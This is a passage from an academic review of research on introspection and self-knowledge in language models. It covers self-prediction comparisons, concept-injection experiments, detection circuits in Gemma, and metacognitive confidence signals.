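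When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen judged Llama's correctness better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers, which makes the task more like marking an exam than self-assessment. They also found that Qwen3-8B judged its own answers better when trained on the records of eight models, including its own, than when trained on its own record alone, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. So the other models' records contained useful information that its own did not.

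Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide privileged information because models tend to succeed on the same questions. If two models are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions, an outsider that perfectly predicted its own success could use the same predictions for the other model and be right 80% of the time, with no information about that model. They therefore trained probes on three models' hidden states for each question and looked separately at the questions that only one model in a pair got right.

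Across all questions, probes on a model's own states generally did no better than probes on another model's. On questions where the models differed, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the factual advantage comes from the model retrieving its own memories, since it grows through the layers. Its size should be interpreted with caution, because on these questions the outside model succeeds when the model being predicted fails, so any sign of the outside model's success would mislead the probe. The result also concerns information that a trained probe can extract, which a model may not use when it rates its confidence.

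Training can make models better at reporting what they know. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate prompts, whether they knew the answers. They then rewarded versions of each model for answering correctly and for claims to know that matched whether they answered correctly. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 claimed to know the answers to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 71% and 31%. The model had become better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but this doesn't show that it originally had an unused ability to monitor itself. Training could have created the ability, or taught the model which questions it tends to get wrong.

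### Sampling temperature and the cost of outside knowledge

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. This definition doesn't require a model to predict itself better than an outsider can. Their main example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a system picks the next token from the model's probabilities. If one token has a probability of 80% and the only alternative has 20% at a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises to 94% at 0.5 and falls to 67% at 2.

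The system applies the temperature setting in the last step of generating a token, so the model can only infer the temperature from text it has already written. A Gemini model inferred it correctly in some cases, which Comșa and Shanahan regard as a minimal example of introspection. They reject Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem, which included reading the poem aloud several times, because Gemini was probably imitating what human writers say.

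Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, consider this definition too weak. If a nurse takes a sleeping patient's temperature and later shows the patient the thermometer, the patient can correctly report a fever. The fever caused the reading and so helped cause the report, but the patient learned about it the same way anyone else could. They propose that a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider with no special knowledge could with the same amount of computation or less.

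A model that wrote a sentence and judged its temperature from the wording would fail this test, because someone else could prompt the model and judge the sentence just as easily. It could pass if it instead read a setting from its own internal configuration and an outsider would need a probe that takes much more effort to find it. Taking effort into account also avoids the problem that the input always determines the hidden states.

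Taken literally, though, the criterion also counts against the positive result of Binder and colleagues. An outsider could run Llama on the original prompt and read the second character of its answer. This would take about as much compute as asking Llama to predict that character, and would be far more reliable than Llama's predictions, which were 48.5% accurate. Song and colleagues still cite that experiment as evidence of privileged self-access. They may have meant an outsider who can run a different model but not the one being predicted.

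To test whether models can report their own temperature, Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the real setting. They were evidently judging by the sentence's style, which the prompt had largely determined.

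The researchers then compared models' reports about their own sentences with other models' judgements of the same sentences. Models had no advantage on their own text, but no group did better than guessing, so this comparison is weaker than one in which an outsider succeeds. A model could have an advantage here by checking whether it had given the words in the sentence a low probability, but these models apparently didn't use that information.

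### Predictions without extra training

Experiments without fine-tuning are more relevant to in-context learning because they test abilities a model already has. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. For pairs such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", they measured how much more probability each model assigned to one sentence than the other, then asked the model which was better. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match another model's.

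A model is also more similar to itself than to any other model, so its answers may fit its own probabilities best even without privileged access. The researchers controlled for how closely each pair of models' probabilities agreed. Some of the models were nearly identical, differing only in the random seed used in training. After this control, the models' answers fit their own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. The same was true when they chose between two words to continue a text, even for nonsense sentences and random sequences with no right answer.

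Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity in this way, so part of the 15-point advantage they found may reflect differences between Llama and GPT-4o. But the language experiment is also limited, because models had to judge which sentence or word was better, not which one they would give a higher probability. A model could answer using what it had learned about grammar, even if it could have reported its own probabilities in response to a different question.

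Xiao and colleagues also tested correctness predictions without fine-tuning. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of five models.

| Model answering | Mistral 7B predicts | Qwen2.5-7B predicts | Llama 3.1 8B predicts | Qwen3-8B predicts | Gemma 3 4B predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.633 | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.693 |
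| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.532 | 0.679 | 0.717 | 0.819 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.794 | 0.633 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.822 | 0.587 |

The five self-predictions average 0.685 and the other twenty average 0.694, so there is no self-advantage overall. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of every model, including itself, but it predicted itself less well than it predicted the others. Mistral predicted itself better than it predicted the others, but every other model also predicted Mistral best, which suggests that its errors were easier to spot. In a separate test without training, which included only Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the self-advantage was about 0.03, but for the same pair in this table it is less than 0.01.

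A model's self-assessments can be useful even if it predicts itself no better than an outsider can. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. Effort and ability generally predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. Effort was most useful for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were most useful for recalling facts. Using the most predictive rating for each model raised AUROC by an average of about 7 to 10 percentage points over confidence alone, although choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results will exaggerate the gain somewhat.

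An effort rating resembles the cues that Koriat thought people use, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. But the models gave their ratings after answering, so they could have judged effort from the question and the length of their response. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether the ratings reflect introspection. Asking a second model to rate the same questions and answers would show whether the first model's ratings contained information that the second model couldn't get from the text.

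*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour more than explanations from outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. Some models could have drawn on their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which are not reasoning models. The outside explanations came from different model families, so similarity between the explaining model and the explained model could still account for some of the advantage. A model may also mention the considerations that usually influence it without observing how they influenced it in a particular case.

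### Learning about a model from its record

None of these comparisons tests whether a model learns more about itself from examples in a prompt than an outsider would. Xiao and colleagues tested only whether an outsider learns from such examples. For each new question, they gave a predictor the five most similar questions from another model's record, with that model's responses and whether they were right. With these examples, Qwen3-32B's AUROC for predicting whether answers were right rose from 0.725 to 0.796 for Gemma 3 27B and from 0.833 to 0.862 for Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve in either case.

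So a capable enough model can use in-context learning to assess a different model without access to that model's hidden states. The examples may also have helped Qwen answer the new questions correctly. Either way, a record can improve predictions without any self-monitoring.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions of their own behavior with an outsider's predictions from the same record. They measured how often models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure or breaking a policy, and how these rates varied between situations. For example, a model might abandon correct answers more often in law than in physics. The models then predicted their own rates from different kinds of information. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

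| Information in the prompt | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28, outside analyst with the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, asked about AI agents in general |

The outside analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been better at prediction than some of the smaller models. But the models also predicted their own behaviour no better after reading their own record than after reading another model's. This comparison is close to the control missing from the coding-contract experiment, and the result suggests that a model treats its own record much as it would treat another model's.

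On some tests, there may have been little to learn about the individual model. In the tests of academic ability, mostly the same subjects were hard for all the models, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. In tests of whether agents follow policies, the figure was as high as 97%, so there was much more to learn about the individual model. However, the prompt for those tests showed only the start of a long interaction, which would make the outcome hard to predict even for a model with good access to its current state.

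Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but not better at identifying their own tendencies. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some of its self-predictions, but it also changed the behaviour the model was predicting. The trained model therefore partly described how it had behaved before training.

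## What the internal mechanisms show

If a model could predict its own behaviour much better than any outsider could, it would have privileged access, but that wouldn't show how it made the predictions. Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient, and that behaviour alone can never establish whether a model introspects. Researchers have therefore started to look inside models for a process that monitors another process.

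### What would count as a second-order process

A model that classifies the sentiment of a review already computes its answer from its own hidden states, and nobody calls this introspection. Singh and colleagues point out that a label computed from hidden states seems private only to an observer, who can't see those states in the text. The model may process that label like any other.

They look for evidence of a second-order process, using three signs from psychology. First, two people can be equally good at a task while one person's confidence is a much better guide to whether they are right. Second, disrupting certain prefrontal areas of the brain can impair people's confidence judgements without affecting their task performance. Third, the two kinds of process fail differently, since a first-order failure gives a wrong answer, while a second-order failure can give a right answer with the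 wrong confidence.

A researcher could look for a component that affects a language model's confidence separately from its answers. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.80. If disabling one component left accuracy at 80% but reduced the AUROC to 0.50, that component would be a candidate for second-order processing. But it might only convert an existing signal into a percentage, so the researcher would also have to find out what information it uses.

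Other accounts of self-knowledge are less demanding. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use for other people's. Keith Frankish and François Kammerer define introspection as a process by which a system represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan also follow philosophers who play down privileged access, and take no position on how introspection works in people. On views like these, a simple mechanism could be enough for self-knowledge if it played the right role. Singh and colleagues accept that such notions exist, but say that they are easy to satisfy and that recent claims about introspective models concern something else.

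### Detecting an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tests whether models detect changes that a researcher makes to their hidden states. He sets four conditions for a model's report about its internal state to count as introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred the state from text it has already written. The model must also represent the state internally as its own before reporting it.

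The fourth condition excludes cases where a model names a concept only because the word has become likely. If a researcher stimulates the units that make a model say "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" for this reason. Lindsey instead asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Making "love" more likely doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes", so the model needs some further step. He acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence that the model meets the condition.

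Lindsey computed a vector for the concept "bread" by recording a model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for the same request with other words in place of "bread". He then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model answered, he added a multiple of the concept vector to its hidden states at one layer.

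Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, they detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A response counted only if it reported the injected thought before mentioning the concept. In 100 control trials with no injection, the production models never reported an injected thought. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, far below 20%.

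Sometimes the model failed to report the injected concept, but the concept still affected what it wrote. After Lindsey injected "ocean", for example, one response was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Injection might also just make a model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Claude unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But in Mistral-22B, Godet found that injection caused a similar shift towards "yes" for the introspective question and for questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. Godet later found above-chance detection on a task that didn't involve answering yes or no, so this bias doesn't explain every positive result.

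The prompt made a large difference. The original prompt specified what the model should look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey made it look as if Claude had answered a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. When he injected the concept "bread" before the word appeared, Claude more often said it was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the concept after the word had no such effect, so Claude's answer depended on its earlier hidden states.

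Claude may have been comparing the word with what it had been about to say. That would use information about its own earlier processing, though perhaps only as an error signal does. Injection had the greatest effect at a layer just over halfway through the model and was not effective at the layer that had worked best in the first experiment. Lindsey concludes that different mechanisms probably support the two abilities.

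### Altered activations and altered prompts

A model might detect an injected concept only because something seems abnormal. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and inserted sentences such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi" into the prompt. These sentences push a model towards a concept through ordinary text.

At first, the models could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened. Like Claude, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B reported a fair number of the injected thoughts, with few false positives. But they also reported injected thoughts when only the text had changed. Qwen 2.5 72B almost never reported any intervention.

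The researchers then had the models choose among three answers: an injected thought, a manipulated prompt, or neither. Llama performed near chance and chose "injected thought" too often. Gemma was strongly biased toward "neither", and Qwen rarely reported either intervention. None of the three models reliably distinguished changes to its activations from changes to its prompt.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' success with two options may reflect a general ability to detect anomalies. The result is good evidence that these models don't represent an injection as specifically internal, or at least can't report it that way. However, a model could recognize the manipulated prompts just by reading them. Gemma's tendency to answer "neither" suggests it also had trouble with the task itself, which makes its failure harder to interpret.

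Where the injection is made may also matter. The best three-way results came from injecting at layer 2, before most of the model's processing, where changing the hidden states is probably more like changing the input. Lindsey's best results came from a much later layer. But Singh and colleagues also tried late layers and reported each model's best settings, so moving the injection did not solve the problem for these models.

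In a different task, Claude could distinguish an injected concept from the text it was reading. Lindsey injected an unrelated concept into Claude's activations while it read a sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. Opus 4 and 4.1 often succeeded at both, and every Claude model tested did much better than chance. The task required access to both the text and the injected concept, but Claude did not have to judge whether an unknown change had come from the text or from an intervention. Singh and colleagues couldn't give Claude their own test because outsiders can't alter its activations.

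Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, gave models prompts containing ten labelled words. Without changing the text, they injected a concept at one of the words or did nothing, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't get clues from its own writing. The table averages the results over six ways of labelling the words.

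| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" when nothing was injected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would find the right one 10% of the time. The models did so far more often, but Llama was unreliable on unaltered prompts. When the labels were digits in random order, it answered "none" for only 4 of 30 such prompts. Zou and colleagues also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary test, so the values in the first column would be lower for concepts chosen at random.

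Two controls suggest that the models were responding to something more specific than an odd word or a large change in activations. Replacing a word in the prompt with the name of the concept, without any injection, did not lead the models to locate it well. Injecting random directions of the same size didn't work either. But these models never had to distinguish a change to the text from a change to the activations, which the other models had failed to do.

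Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as a form of introspection, rather than an alternative to it, if the model's report depends on an internal change, doesn't rely on what the model has written and isn't a direct translation of the injected concept. Someone might hear ringing without knowing whether it comes from the room or her ears. If it comes from her ears, she has detected an internal change by these criteria. Singh and colleagues would also want her to be able to tell it from ringing in the room.

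### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with large open models, which could often detect that a concept had been injected but could not reliably name it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept, and wrong guesses came earlier than right ones.

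Lederman and Mahowald propose a mechanism that detects only that something is unusual, whereas a model that read its hidden states directly might be expected to identify the concept as well. They consider this mechanism consistent with leading theories of introspection in philosophy and psychology. People can also notice a change in their state and be wrong about what it is.

A model could report an anomaly after a concept is injected without having any special access to its internal states. The injected concept changes which words the model expects, so the ordinary text of the prompt may seem improbable, and the model could be reporting that mismatch. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lederman and Mahowald found this could explain some of the behaviour but not all of it.

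### The circuit behind a detection report

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B turns an injection into a report. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the model detected about 39% of the injections with no false positives.

They first checked whether concepts were detectable only because their vectors pointed in a direction that made Gemma answer "yes". If so, reversing a vector should stop Gemma from detecting it. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. For 23% of these pairs, Gemma detected the injection in both directions. A single "yes" direction can't explain this, although one direction did account for part of the difference between concepts.

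The circuit has two main stages, both in the parts of the layers that process each token separately. Macar and colleagues divided the activity there into features, which are patterns that often correspond to something recognisable. Some features, which they call gates, promote the answer "no". The main gate is most active when nothing has been injected, and becomes less active when an injection is strong in either direction. Features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, respond to injections and suppress the gates. Once the gates are suppressed enough, Gemma can report an injected thought.

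To test the gates, the researchers injected concepts but set 200 gate features to the values they would have had without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead ran Gemma without an injection but set the gates to the values they take during one, it reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore help cause the reports. There are far more evidence carriers, perhaps hundreds of thousands, and no small group of them was essential.

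Naming the injected concept depends less on the gates than detecting the injection does. The researchers began Gemma's answer by stating that it had detected an injected thought, so it only had to name the concept. It did so correctly 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time with the gates reset. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection from identification. But both are reports about the injection, whereas Singh and colleagues want a separation between doing a task and judging how well one is doing it.

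Zou and colleagues found a similar split in their task. A group of 32 attention heads affected whether a model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it reported. In one experiment, they replaced the first group's outputs with those from an injection at one word, and the later heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the word used for the later heads about 38% to 40% of the time, and the word used for the first group 3% to 5%.

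Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no attention head that was important by itself. Zou and colleagues' task may need such heads because information about the change has to travel from the injected word to the end of the prompt. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B to detect injections, and disabling attention heads hardly affected detection there either. Different concept vectors gradually turned towards a shared direction as they passed through the layers. The three studies used different models and tasks, so they may have found different mechanisms.

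Which concepts a model can detect may depend partly on which ones it can put into words. Macar and colleagues found that the direction separating detected from undetected concepts had a correlation of 0.61 with how strongly a concept's vector promoted its own name. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues studied which representations models can verbalise in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (July 2026). In psychology, a global workspace is a shared store that makes information available to many processes. A representation isn't metacognitive just because a model can verbalise it. For example, a representation of bread can lead a model to say "bread" without representing anything about the model.

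### Why the circuit leaves both readings open

Gemma can't reliably detect injected thoughts before post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on text into an assistant. When asked, it gave a positive answer about 40% of the time whether or not a thought had been injected. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared after training on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, but not after training on the preferred responses alone.

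Post-training also seems to discourage models from reporting what they detect. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations responsible for refusing requests. With a weaker injection than before, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from 0% to 7.3%.

This could be a change in bias rather than sensitivity. In signal detection terms, a detection rate of 63.8% with 7.3% false positives corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8. With the same d′ and a cut-off strict enough to give only 10.8% detections, the expected false positive rate is about 0.1%, which an experiment would usually measure as zero. The original Gemma may therefore have had an equally good signal but been much more reluctant to report it.

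Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations in every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts, using examples of the correct report for trials with and without an injection. On 100 other concepts, the vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points, with no false positives. The share of trials in which Gemma both detected and named the concept rose by 54.7 points.

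The added vector was the same in every trial, so the information about whether there had been an injection had to come from the rest of the model. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mostly strengthens abilities Gemma already has and makes its reports more assertive. Singh and colleagues agree that the reports depend heavily on a criterion set by post-training, but say the underlying signal could still be first-order anomaly detection.

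The circuit fits either reading. Gemma has a process that responds to unusual internal activity and controls a report about it, which may satisfy a functional definition of introspection. But some of the strongest evidence carriers also respond to interjections and changes of direction in informal text. They may have developed to process surprising language, especially since models don't normally encounter injected concepts in training. Researchers could test this by giving Gemma the manipulated prompts from the three-way experiment and checking whether they suppress the same gates. If they did, the gates would be responding to unusual content whatever its source.

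### Knowing what one knows

Models also have mechanisms for judging whether they know something, a more familiar kind of self-assessment. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in models' activations that indicate whether a model recognises a person, film or other entity. Adding these directions to the activations could make a chat model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about entities it didn't know.

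The directions also affected attention heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt. This resembles control as well as monitoring, because the recognition signal influences whether the model retrieves and uses what it knows. Ferrando and colleagues found the directions using the base model, before chat training, and suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

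Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude. Lindsey notes that it appears to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the entity, and cites this as an example of how a model could answer questions about its knowledge without introspecting on its activations. Separate circuits are one of the signs that Singh and colleagues look for, but this circuit may be responding to how familiar the name is rather than to the retrieval of facts. Familiarity is also one of the cues in Koriat's account of human memory.

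A model can recognise a name without knowing the particular fact it is asked about. If the circuit only recognises names, it should make the model overconfident in these cases, whereas if it monitors retrieval, its signal should drop when the model fails to find the fact. One could help distinguish these possibilities by comparing questions that use the same name but differ in whether the model knows the answer.

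In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, predictions read from their activations had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on new topics.

They compared these predictions with the accuracy and output consistency of the original model's answers. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Output consistency was how concentrated the probability was on one option, correct or not. To calculate consistency, they divided the entropy of the answers by its maximum and subtracted the result from 1. The table gives three examples with four options.

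| Probabilities, correct option first | Accuracy | Output consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Consistency is a good guide to accuracy if the answers a model gives most often are usually right, but it can't be used to tell the first row from the last. On medical questions about new topics, the predictions of one Qwen model correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was often very confident on questions where it kept choosing the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the new topics were more like the training topics, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Yax and colleagues found that models learned to track consistency early in training and could do so across datasets. They learned to track accuracy later, and only for questions close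 to the training data.

How consistently a model answers a question is a fact about the model, and an outsider might have to ask the question many times to measure it. Predicting that consistency is therefore closer to self-monitoring than recognising a difficult topic is. But the confident errors don't show a separate failure of self-monitoring, because the confidence is wrong for the same reason as the answer. The trained network also could no longer answer questions, so it was predicting how the model behaved before this training rather than monitoring its own attempts.

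Models may have a similar signal without this training. In the Delegate Game, Ackerman found that a model's decisions to pass on a question were related to the entropy of its earlier answers. A model can't read its final token probabilities while it is still computing them, so Ackerman suggests it may use a related signal from earlier layers, though he did not look for the circuit.

### What bears on in-context learning

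Most of these experiments relate to in-context learning only by analogy. In the concept-injection experiments, the prompt explains the task but gives no labelled examples. The known-entity mechanism concerns facts learned in training, and the accuracy predictors learned through weight updates. These results show that models can contain signals about their own states, but not that in-context learning uses or produces them.

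However, information in a prompt can affect such reports. Macar and colleagues describe work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), who injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Giving the model an accurate account of how introspection might work raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%. This counts as in-context learning under Lampinen and colleagues' broad definition. But the information may only have made the model more likely to report a signal it already had, as the trained vector apparently did in Gemma.

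The neurofeedback experiments examine in-context learning, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also altered hidden states during the task. The labels shifted, but the researchers did not identify the components that produced them. Ackerman put a record of earlier results in the game's prompt but did not trace how the model used it.

A study of the neurofeedback circuit could use two prompts with the same sentences, one labeling them by an ordinary property, such as sentiment, and the other by activations that text-only predictors can't estimate. Disabling the heads that carry function vectors would probably harm performance on both, because both prompts require the model to infer a task. If disabling another component harmed only the predictions of activation labels, that component would be a candidate for the mechanism that monitors activations.

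The same approach would work for confidence. A researcher could give a model a record of its successes and failures, as in the coding contract experiment, and look for a component that changes its later confidence estimates but not its performance on the task. Swapping in another model's record, the control that experiment lacked, would show whether the component responds differently to the model's own results.
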